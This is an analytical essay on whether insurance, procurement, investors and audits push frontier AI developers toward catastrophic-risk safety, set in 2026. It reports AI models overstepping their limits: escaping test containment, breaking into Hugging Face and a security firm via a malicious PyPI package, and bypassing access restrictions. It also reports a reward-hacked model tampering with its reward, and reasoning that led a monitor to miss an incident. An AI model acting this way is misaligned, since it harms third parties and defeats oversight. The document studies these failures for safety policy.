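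The terms of METR's investigation of the break-in excluded the model's training, but an insurer handling a claim could ask for the training records as a condition of payment, because liability policies usually require the customer to cooperate when the insurer investigates. The insurer would probably keep what it learned confidential, though, as Schwarcz and Wolff's account of cyber breaches suggests.

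Insurers are more likely to respond with another exclusion. Before the breach, Leung and colleagues predicted that insurers worried about shared models would introduce specific limits on combined losses, or exclusions for events that begin at a model's provider. An escape from a developer's test environment could count as such an event. The exclusion would protect insurers from the next breach without improving the developer's containment.

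### Gallagher Re and the Mythos model

Anthropic released its Mythos model only to vetted partners because it was so good at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re asked how insurers could price the risk from a model they could not examine. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) summarises Gallagher Re's report.

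Gallagher Re compared the situation with the period before the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017, when tools leaked from the US National Security Agency had made sophisticated attacks easier to launch, automate and spread. AI could do the same faster. The average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack had fallen from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026, leaving customers little time to patch.

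Anthropic's restriction probably reduced this danger for a while, since fewer attackers could use the model. But Gallagher Re doubted that it would help for long, because the UK AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 performed about as well on the same hacking tests. Insurers objected to the lack of access, though they also benefited from the restriction. Opening the model to more evaluators would have given insurers better information, but more copies and users would also have given attackers more ways to reach it.

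The UK institute had tested Mythos, so there was independent evidence of the hazard, but insurers needed an estimate of how much money their customers might lose. To estimate losses from a hacking score, an insurer would have to know how many attackers could get the model, which systems they would attack, how quickly the victims would repair them, and how many of those victims it insured.

Gallagher Re's wider criticism was that common benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, do not predict losses. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored about 98% on a well-known programming test, so the test could no longer distinguish between strong models. A high score does not show that a model behaves consistently, and developers increasingly train models on the test material. Narrow tests also encourage developers to build similar models, which are more likely to fail together. No current test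 measures whether one fault would cause claims from many policyholders at once.

Better testing need not be expensive. Running the Intelligence Index, a broad set of tests from the firm Artificial Analysis, on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, which insurers could easily afford for a policy with a $25 million limit. But insurers would learn more from it about ordinary performance than about hacking or biological weapons, and they would still need the developer's permission to test a restricted model.

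Gallagher Re expected "higher premiums, narrower coverage or both" if independent evaluators remained shut out. The hospitals, retailers and banks that buy cyber insurance would bear most of that cost. Insurers had identified what they needed from a frontier developer, but Anthropic would not pay the higher premiums on those policies, so its financial reason to admit the evaluators would be weak.

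### Judged by the four questions

Insurers named some hazards that resemble loss of control, and a few offered to cover them. The most explicit description of weapons misuse and autonomous operation came from Anthropic's prospectus, which securities law required in order to inform investors. It described the danger more plainly than the product descriptions that Leung and colleagues collected.

Beazley, Munich Re and AIUC all required information from customers or examined a product, but their checks concerned particular businesses and products. Gallagher Re's complaint shows how little an insurer could learn about a restricted frontier model. Companies that needed cover in order to sell could lose sales if their answers did not satisfy an insurer. OpenAI and Anthropic had so little insurance compared with the money they had raised that losing it would have changed little.

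Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI. This is the best candidate for a change in a developer's behaviour prompted by insurers, since an insurer exposed to catastrophic losses might want a training run held back. Unless private policy terms come to light that link the delay to an insurer, however, it is better evidence of a developer's own commitments than of market demand. In its prospectus, Anthropic attributes decisions to hold back a model to its own evaluations and monitoring, and the mandatory checks it asked for would be imposed by law.

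## Whether buyers will pay to prevent harm to others

OpenAI and Anthropic could operate without insurance, but they need customers. If large banks refused to sign contracts until a developer had shown that its models give no real help with biological weapons, the developer would have a strong reason to run the tests and fix the failures. Those who doubt that banks would insist usually argue that the harm is an externality, meaning it falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller.

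### The argument, premise by premise

Buyers pay for what affects them. A hospital will pay more for a transcription tool that mishears fewer drug doses, because wrong doses hurt its patients and bring lawsuits. A catastrophe would mostly harm people other than the buyer, so purchasing staff have little reason to mention it in a contract or a questionnaire. A developer therefore wins no sales by spending money to prevent one, and a rival that skips the expense can charge less or release sooner.

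Trout makes the second premise more precise by separating product accidents, which hurt a company's customers, from non-product accidents, which hurt anyone else. His examples from frontier AI show that both kinds can be large.

| | Product accident | Non-product accident |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user comes to minor harm by following a chatbot's bad advice | A model reproduces somebody's copyrighted text |
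| Rare, above $100 million | A coding agent puts a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down |

In the simplest economic models of product accidents, customers understand the danger and pay less for a riskier product, so the seller has a reason to make it safer even if nobody could sue. When rival products are close substitutes, sellers may spend more on safety than it is worth. The incentive to make products safer weakens when customers can't see how safe a product is. When accidents harm people other than the customers, the market doesn't provide this incentive, and liability has to supply it.

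Trout applies this to hallucination, the tendency of language models to present invented claims as fact. Unreliable models deter customers, so a developer that solved hallucination would gain a large advantage over its rivals, and developers undoubtedly spend a lot trying. Work to prevent very unlikely disasters offers no such "substantial or reliable competitive advantage".

As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. That share hardly changed when the question listed work on biased AI as an example of safety research, but fewer people chose "much more". Trout infers that developers neglect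 catastrophic risks in particular. The evidence suggests neglect, but indifferent customers are only one possible cause. Trout also blames the race for market share and overconfident founders.

Weil, whose contrast between AI and electric lamps rests on the same distinction, also describes a market that does protect strangers. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well new cars avoid hitting pedestrians, who did not choose the car or its design. Insurers have a reason to care because nearly every state requires car owners to carry insurance for the people they injure. The insurers therefore pay for pedestrians' injuries and pass part of the cost on to drivers through premiums. Without these laws, car buyers would have much less reason to ask about pedestrian safety.

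### A $100 million precaution

The developer in the earlier example has a 0.1% yearly chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, and a $100 million precaution would halve that chance, which is worth $500 million a year to society. If one of its customers is a bank that would bear 0.01% of the harm, the bank stands to lose $100 million, but halving a 0.1% chance of that loss is worth only $50,000 a year to it. A thousand such customers would bear a tenth of the harm, and the precaution would be worth $50 million a year to them together. It would be worth another $25 million a year to the developer, if the developer has $50 billion to lose. The total of $75 million is less than the precaution costs, so nobody buys it, although it would make society $400 million a year better off.

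The customers would have to bear 15% of the harm before the total reached $100 million. Even then, they would have to agree to pay. The bank is safer if the developer takes the precaution, whether or not the bank contributed. The same is true of the other customers, so each would rather let the others pay.

The result depends heavily on the chance of disaster. If the chance were 1% a year instead of 0.1%, halving it would be worth $250 million to the developer alone, and even a purely selfish developer would buy the precaution without asking customers to contribute. The argument is therefore strongest for risks that are very unlikely, or that developers believe are. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is quite probable should worry less about externalities and more that developers disagree about the odds.

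### When the buyer is also a victim

Catastrophes can harm buyers too, so the claim that they fall on strangers is the weakest premise. A widespread cyberattack would hit companies that use AI. Banks are particularly exposed, because one bank's failure can spread to others that lent to it. If a chatbot helped cause an engineered pandemic, many of the people killed would be its users.

But being a possible victim gives a buyer a reason to pay only if paying makes it safer. A better lamp makes its buyer's house safer, but a bank that buys its AI from the most careful developer is just as exposed to criminals who use a careless developer's model. Economists call this kind of protection a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they paid. So even buyers who care a great deal about catastrophe may not pay for a safer supplier, because choosing a supplier is a poor way to prevent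 one.

A buyer's choice of supplier does matter when the danger comes from the product itself. If a bank lets an agent move money and the agent stops obeying its operators, the bank suffers first. It therefore has good reason to ask about limits on what the agent can do without permission, who sees its logs, and how quickly someone can switch it off. Such safeguards protect against a small loss of control, and competition should reward developers that offer them. But Trout notes that business customers find AI systems very hard to evaluate, because the systems are complex and change quickly, and developers disclose little about their training data.

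Customers also have no such reason to ask about models they have not bought. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, which makes the incident similar to Trout's example of a large non-product accident.

Customers might instead punish a developer after a disaster. Trout looks at nuclear power, where the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 turned the public and regulators in each country against the whole industry. Japan kept nearly all its reactors shut for several years, including those whose operators had no part in the accident. Trout expects AI developers to share a reputation too. If he is right, a careful developer would suffer for a careless rival's disaster, and the rival would bear only part of the damage to the industry's reputation, so both would have less incentive to prevent disasters.

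### What contracts put in writing

Standard contracts leave most large losses with the customer. CSIS quotes OpenAI's business terms, which limit OpenAI's total liability to what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event. Suppose a manufacturer pays OpenAI $2 million a year, and an agent built on OpenAI's model shuts down the manufacturer's plants at a cost of $300 million. The manufacturer could recover at most $2 million from OpenAI. If the same fault hit a thousand such customers, they would lose $300 billion and OpenAI would owe them at most $2 billion.

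Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms, according to CSIS. The main exception is the indemnity for intellectual-property claims, which does not cover deaths, injuries, cyberattacks carried out with AI, or harm from an agent's own actions. Gallagher Re adds that the contracts typically include no performance warranty.

A liability cap weakens the discipline that Trout expects for product accidents, because a developer that causes a customer a huge loss pays only a small part of it and otherwise risks only its reputation. But the cap also gives customers a stronger reason to care about safety, since they bear the rest of the loss. A company whose use of AI injures a stranger may have to compensate the stranger but recover very little from the developer.

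Customers with a reason to object have little power to do so. CSIS reports that large companies routinely accept terms from frontier developers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because there are only a handful of developers and the alternative is to do without frontier AI. CSIS also gives the developers' defence, which is that they cannot yet price their own exposure and so can hardly be expected to take on their customers' as well.

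The liability cap binds only the parties to the contract. A family that lost someone in an AI-assisted attack never agreed to OpenAI's terms and could sue for the full harm, subject to the company's ability to pay. For catastrophes, the caps mainly show how little bargaining power customers have, and customers who cannot get compensation for their own losses are unlikely to win protection for other people.

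Buyers also lack a common list of questions. Cyber insurers' questionnaires became, in effect, the checklist for corporate computer security in the 2010s, but CSIS finds no equivalent for AI. A bank that wanted to ask about biological misuse would have to write the question itself and judge the answer without much help. Some banks may well have done so, but neither side has to publish such exchanges.

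The US government's reviews of Anthropic have been much more demanding than a purchasing department's spreadsheet. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense officials vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it to support classified work. In June 2025 it also received the highest federal cloud-security authorisations for unclassified information. But these reviews protect the buyer, since they assess whether a supplier can keep the government's information safe.

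### The Pentagon drops Anthropic

A government should be the best-placed buyer to solve the problem, because it is responsible for the third parties who would be harmed. If half of the $1 trillion harm fell on its citizens, the $100 million precaution would be worth $250 million a year to them, and the government could reasonably pay for it alone. But in 2026, the largest public dispute between a frontier developer and a government customer was over restrictions the government wanted removed.

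US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all restrictions on its use of Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to lift its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that all the department's contracts for AI services allow any lawful use.

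Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He thought autonomous weapons might one day be critical for defence, and offered to work with the department on making the technology more reliable. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind AI, because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

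The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he pointed out is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, DW reported. In remarks carried by Common Dreams, he called the demand to use Claude for all lawful purposes "a simple, commonsense request" and said no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed less about how to use Claude than about whether a supplier may set limits in advance.

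Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth directed his department to label the company a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier it regards as a possible source of sabotage or spying. The department cancelled its contracts, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

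Two courts then reached opposite conclusions under different laws. In August the district court in California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its opinions. It found that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

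In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing national-security work. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The department could therefore see a safeguard as a hazard. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree.

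Part of this was ordinary purchasing. Any customer may reject a vendor's terms, and the district court accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier. Hegseth's remark about other vendors describes the competition that the externality argument predicts, in which a seller that insists on protecting outsiders loses the sale to one that doesn't. By mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models.

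The ban on contractors was an exercise of state power, and it probably did Anthropic far more damage than losing the original agreement. That agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than one day of the company's revenue by the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business.

The dispute is weaker evidence about the gravest risks. Making a biological weapon is illegal, so a contract for all lawful uses would not have permitted it. The department was also buying for war, and a public health agency might reward restraint that a military customer resents. But the one health agency in the court record, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also had trouble with a safeguard. In 2025 it used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to make the model usable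 for its mission, and nothing in the record shows that the agency was dissatisfied with the result. The court does not describe the prompts, but filters against biological misuse would probably obstruct people who study disease. Customers with legitimate work will experience a filter mainly as an obstacle, even if it protects everyone else.

### What shareholders stand to lose

If a developer is ruined, its investors bear the loss more directly than its customers do. Trout discusses a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric, who point out that the owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its present assets. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, put Anthropic's valuation at nearly $1 trillion in June 2026. If a catastrophe made those shares worthless, halving a 0.1% yearly chance of it would be worth about $500 million a year to shareholders,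 five times what the precaution costs. On these figures, a developer should buy the precaution for its owners' sake, even if customers pay nothing towards it.

This seriously weakens the externality argument for precautions that cost only money, but many important precautions also take time. If an extra month of testing let a rival win customers and reduced the company's value by 1%, the shareholders would lose $10 billion, as much as the precaution would save them in twenty years. Trout thinks that for many startups, falling behind is a more vivid threat to survival than a rare disaster. Like an insurer that has reached its policy limit, shareholders also have no financial reason to care how much worse a disaster gets once their shares are worthless.

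On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it was taking its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. Roytburg describes investors having to consider whether Anthropic's valuation reflected the chance that officials could switch off its main product overnight. One analyst she interviewed thought OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model. This is a financial incentive to be careful about dangerous capabilities, but it came from a government order and would fade if investors expected the government to lose interest.

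Amazon's role in the episode is the closest example here of a commercial partner acting against a dangerous capability. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, and it also sells rival models. According to press reports, its researchers found that they could get information about software vulnerabilities out of Fable by rephrasing a question. They took the finding to the White House, and the restriction followed. Some reports suggest they told Anthropic first.

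Amazon may have been alarmed, or it may have been happy to see a competitor stumble, as some analysts told Roytburg. The danger is also in dispute. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that competing models could find them too, and dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the capability as normal in any model that writes secure code. Whatever its motive, Amazon got results through the government, though a company that had invested $8 billion in a developer might have been expected to ask it privately for a fix.

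Other investors backed Anthropic in court in its dispute with the Pentagon, including Omidyar Network, the Nathan Cummings Foundation and several smaller investment groups, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the Washington case. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting the company, in a personal capacity. These groups were defending a developer that had already refused to drop two restrictions, not asking a developer to adopt one.

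### Which way customers moved the safeguards

Procurement gives only partial answers to the four questions. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic named the hazards, and the customer wanted them out of the contract. The government's vetting examined evidence about security. Amazon's researchers examined the model itself, but not as a condition of any purchase. Far more money depended on the Pentagon dispute than on any case involving a certificate or an insurance policy, but Anthropic was penalized for keeping a restriction.

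National-security customers also led Anthropic to offer them Claude with fewer safeguards and restrictions. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The safeguards in the national-security version cannot intervene and only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. By January 2026 the usage policy for defense customers had fewer restrictions than the commercial one, and it permitted offensive cyber operations. Anthropic judged these terms acceptable, and there are reasonable grounds for treating vetted officials differently from anonymous users.

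Anthropic has also voluntarily given up revenue, apparently without any customer asking it to. Amodei says it turned away several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is more than the $100 million that a year of precaution would cost. But the policy also fits Anthropic's wider support for limiting China's access to AI, so it is weak evidence of what the company would spend to reduce a danger when doing so had no such strategic appeal.

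## Whether ordinary precautions also lower catastrophic risk

A customer that worries only about its own losses could still make other people safer. For example, if a bank insists that fewer of its AI supplier's employees can log in to the servers that handle its data, the model's weights on those servers also become harder to steal.

Weil relies on overlaps like this one. He argues that largely the same precautions reduce both insurable and uninsurable losses, and he names tighter security against model theft, stronger containment during testing and use, and closer monitoring of agents. If he is right, it matters less that insurers cannot cover a catastrophe and that buyers will not pay to prevent one, because the money they spend on preventing everyday losses would also lower catastrophic risk somewhat.

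An ordinary precaution lowers catastrophic risk only if it works against catastrophic dangers and developers use it where those dangers could arise. The incidents of 2026 suggest that developers often had suitable precautions but had not applied them in the right places.

### Four hazards

| Hazard | Ordinary control that helps | How far | Why no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Fewer accounts with access, blocked outgoing traffic | A good deal | Commercial checks follow customers' data, and spies are harder to stop than ordinary criminals |
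| Agents exceeding their authority | Limits on tools, live monitoring, a way to stop the agent | A good deal, where someone has switched it on | Developers remove some safeguards for testing |
| Misuse for biological weapons | General misuse filters and logs | Little | The hazard needs its own tests and filters |
| A model that behaves well only when tested | Fixing faulty training tasks | Perhaps a fair amount, but checks on the finished model add little | The model's good behaviour is the evidence that a checker collects |

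Weil's claim fits theft best. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes cutting the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain "model weights or customer data", a single measure that protected both. The company also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which makes it harder for an intruder to send anything out.

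Customers do not seem to have prompted this work, though. Anthropic's security team began it in early April 2026 because it thought the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly since the Mythos model would attract well-resourced attackers. Protecting the model may also have made customers' data safer, which is the reverse of what Weil describes. Developers had also promised to protect weights for their own reasons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found weight security in the safety policies of 11 companies, and Mowshowitz's *Claude 4 You* reports that Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4.

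Monitoring agents also helps prevent both ordinary and catastrophic losses. In July 2026 OpenAI replayed some situations in which a model had taken unwanted actions, this time with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. In one of those, the model noticed that a machine it had been using was gone, logged in to others belonging to the same employee, and tried without success to get into colleagues' machines. Any company that runs agents on its network would want to know about such behavior.

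The best evidence that ordinary precautions overlap with those against catastrophic risk comes from four incidents in which Claude broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises built by an outside partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the connection open. Anthropic later tested whether the safeguards in its commercial products would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. The hacking filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the filter on autonomous actions in Claude Code, its programming tool, would have blocked two.

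Those filters protected customers, but none was running during the exercises, because testers have to remove some safeguards to find out how dangerous a model is. Claude also would not have attacked those companies without the tests for dangerous capabilities.

Milder versions of the same behaviour turned up in everyday work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and got around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. According to a Korean developers' forum's summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), when Claude could not finish a task as instructed, it mostly worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of these actions, but people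 give agents vague tasks every day. An insurer covering a claims-handling agent would want this behaviour fixed, and the fix would presumably also help with agents that have more power.

Ordinary checks do much less to reduce the risk from biological weapons. A hospital wants a model that answers questions about infectious disease correctly, and so does somebody trying to make a pathogen, so better reliability could increase this hazard. Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4 included measures aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company said these measures should cause refusals only on a very narrow set of topics. Most customers would therefore never notice whether the measures existed or worked.

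### Cheating in training

A less obvious overlap is in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for succeeding. Some tasks contain mistakes that let the model collect the reward without doing the work. Developers have a commercial reason to find those mistakes, since a programming assistant that learned to fake test results would be a poor product.

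To test whether such mistakes also lead to more dangerous behavior, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments that models had cheated on or could cheat on, then put it through simulated emergencies. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated outside companies. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

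This is the strongest experimental support for a by-product effect, because it links a routine quality problem to behaviour that could contribute to a catastrophe. However, every emergency was simulated, and Anthropic does not think cheating is the only cause of misaligned behaviour. The experiment also tested whether a model would volunteer dangerous advice to win a reward, not whether it would help someone who asked for it.

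Developers are also responsible for finding faulty tasks. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its practice environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. It had also discovered that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. It traced this to misconfigurations in code that had become messy over time. A good process auditor might notice poor control over code changes and so unknowingly reduce the chance of a deceptive model, but nothing in Anthropic's account indicates that an auditor did so in this case.

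Checking the finished model is less promising. In the most serious of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic re-ran the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

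One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed this incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was happening. The company found no hidden goals and no attempt to conceal evidence, so Mythos 5 was not scheming. A scheming model, however, would have a motive to write convincing excuses. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in their chain of thought, but notes research showing that such reasoning does not always reveal a model's goals.

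### False confidence and rare failures

A certificate can increase risk if people stop looking for problems once they have seen it. Weil compares private certifiers with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Those agencies competed for fees from the companies whose securities they rated and came under pressure to be lenient. Even an honest certifier can mislead people if it certifies a procedure that later fails in practice.

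OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) described a new alarm system. The company expected staff to pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of the highest-priority alert. On 20 September, a research model found a gap in the network's filters and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an alert went out within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

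An auditor who read the procedure in early September would probably have approved it, but asking the staff to rehearse a shutdown might have revealed the fault in a few hours.

The second objection is that developers put their effort where outsiders look. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers. Before July, it had concentrated its monitoring on its largest training runs and internal use of its models, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. Anthropic says its own monitoring missed evaluations, particularly those run by third parties. Product certificates leave out this kind of activity. The objection is plausible, but neither company blames certification for the gaps, and there is no evidence that staff would have watched these areas more closely if they had spent less time on certificates.

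The problem of rare failures is better supported. The four incidents involved seven runs, and Anthropic found no others as severe when it later searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An auditor who picked 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about one chance in 70,000 of seeing any of the seven runs. Six of the runs were among the 141,000 cybersecurity transcripts that Anthropic searched first. An auditor who knew to pick the 1,000 from that group would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one.

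Yet the behaviour was common in the situation that produced it. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing to roughly 30% of the time. An average error rate across ordinary work would not reveal this. Anthropic's audit before release also missed it, because nobody had tested an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution.

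### What checkers could be asked to do later

Defenders of ordinary assurance can reply that it builds skills and records useful for more serious risks. Weil argues that any approach to the most extreme risks would need the same verification infrastructure that insurers would build for insurable ones. An auditor who has learned to sample access logs can learn to sample an agent's transcripts, and a testing firm that already has secure access to a developer's systems can use that access to run a different test.

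Anthropic has already built new tests from its own incidents and from details OpenAI shared about the Hugging Face breach. In a separate set of case studies, Anthropic calls concrete failures, such as an agent altering records or hiding a code change, anchor points for "otherwise-abstract threat models". Researchers could use an insurer's claims files in the same way if the insurer shared them.

Outside review also had an unplanned benefit. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate the other incidents, Anthropic discovered a fourth in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. The prospect of an outsider reading the files made staff collect them more carefully. This is a benefit of assurance, although METR's work does not depend on customers or insurers.

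The argument that existing auditors could be redirected to catastrophic risk is weakest on biology, because experience with privacy audits does not qualify anyone to judge whether a model helps a novice grow a virus. Existing audit infrastructure makes later checks cheaper, but someone would still have to request and pay for them, and commercial customers had shown little interest in doing so.

### What changed developers' practice in 2026

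Developers did change how they train and test models in 2026, sometimes at considerable cost. Their own statements give these reasons.

| When | What changed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic rebuilt its practice environments and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Faults it had found in training; its own view that it had become a bigger target |
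| June | Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline | A US government order |
| August | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and extended monitoring | The Hugging Face breach; signs that its Astra model had critical hacking ability |
| August | Anthropic paused some tests and training, and set rules for outside testers | Its own incidents, one reported by the UK AI Security Institute, and OpenAI's disclosure |
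| September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October | A research model reaching the internet |
| October | Anthropic cut off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it had checked security and monitoring | Unintended actions on real websites |

By November OpenAI trained its frontier models without live internet access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, which summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, presents OpenAI's changes as a response to the July breach. OpenAI had teams of its own models try to escape their test environments. Each model had to pass a safety review before employees could use it, and another before release. To address the September failure, a new system could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job.

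In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". The method comes from ordinary safety practice in other industries, not from AI certificates.

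Incidents were the main stated cause of OpenAI's delays, but its own rules also contributed. Since April 2025, its *Preparedness Framework* had required safeguards during development for any model that reached its Critical level, whether or not the company planned to release it. *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach that level for hacking. OpenAI had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August, and it later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI could have rewritten its rules, but they still had some effect, at least while a breach was recent.

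Governments gave one direct order, in June, and a government tester reported one of the incidents behind Anthropic's August changes. Other pressure came late. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites at least 80 escapes from test environments and asks a court to require safeguards, but OpenAI had made most of its changes before the state sued. By then, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* had also urged governments to require developers to secure their systems, citing the July breach as a reason.

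Neither company's August statement cites a customer, an insurer or a certificate as a reason for the changes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, comes closest to showing an effect of certification. It says that standards including ISO 42001 inform OpenAI's approach to frontier risk, but their influence could be large or negligible.

The stated causes may be incomplete. A company would have little reason to announce that a large customer had threatened to leave, and Anthropic made its August changes two months before it filed to go public. Still, the timing fits the official explanation well. OpenAI restricted its research systems immediately after the breach, and Anthropic began its own search because of OpenAI's disclosure. The pauses were also limited, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*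 (2026) points out that neither company was stopping.

One change resembled procurement. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Testers should confirm before each evaluation that the test environment is sealed, tell the model which systems are off limits, and have a live monitor that ends the exercise if the model strays. Anthropic resumed outside hacking tests with these practices in place. As procurement is supposed to work, a company that had suffered from a partner's mistake demanded precautions against loss of control, though in this case that company was the developer.

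### What would show a by-product effect

Anthropic had held its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for about a year when the earliest of the four incidents occurred, in January 2026. A certified company can therefore still have serious containment failures, though they might have been worse or more frequent without certification.

A fair test would compare the same measurements before and after a developer's first audit. These could include how many accounts can read the model's weights, what share of agent runs somebody monitors live, and how long staff take to stop a run in an unannounced drill. Improvement soon after the audit, including in research systems that the certificate did not cover, would support Weil's claim. If only the certified systems improved, that would instead support the critics who say that developers focus their effort on what is certified.

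Researchers would also have to rule out other explanations. Both companies tightened their systems after July 2026, so a developer certified that summer would look better by autumn even if its auditor had contributed nothing. Comparing it with an uncertified developer over the same months would help, but the largest frontier developers obtained their certificates long ago. A dated record would be more convincing, such as an auditor's finding that a research cluster could reach the internet, followed by the engineers' order to close the connection. Developers could publish such records without revealing much. OpenAI's account of its September escape already gives the times of the alert and the response to the minute.

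## Licensed verifiers and required auditors

Developers seldom publish an auditor's findings about their research systems, and customers and insurers have not made them do so. In 2025 and 2026 some lawmakers proposed that governments intervene. Most of their proposals would leave the checking to private firms called independent verification organizations (IVOs).

### How the model is meant to work

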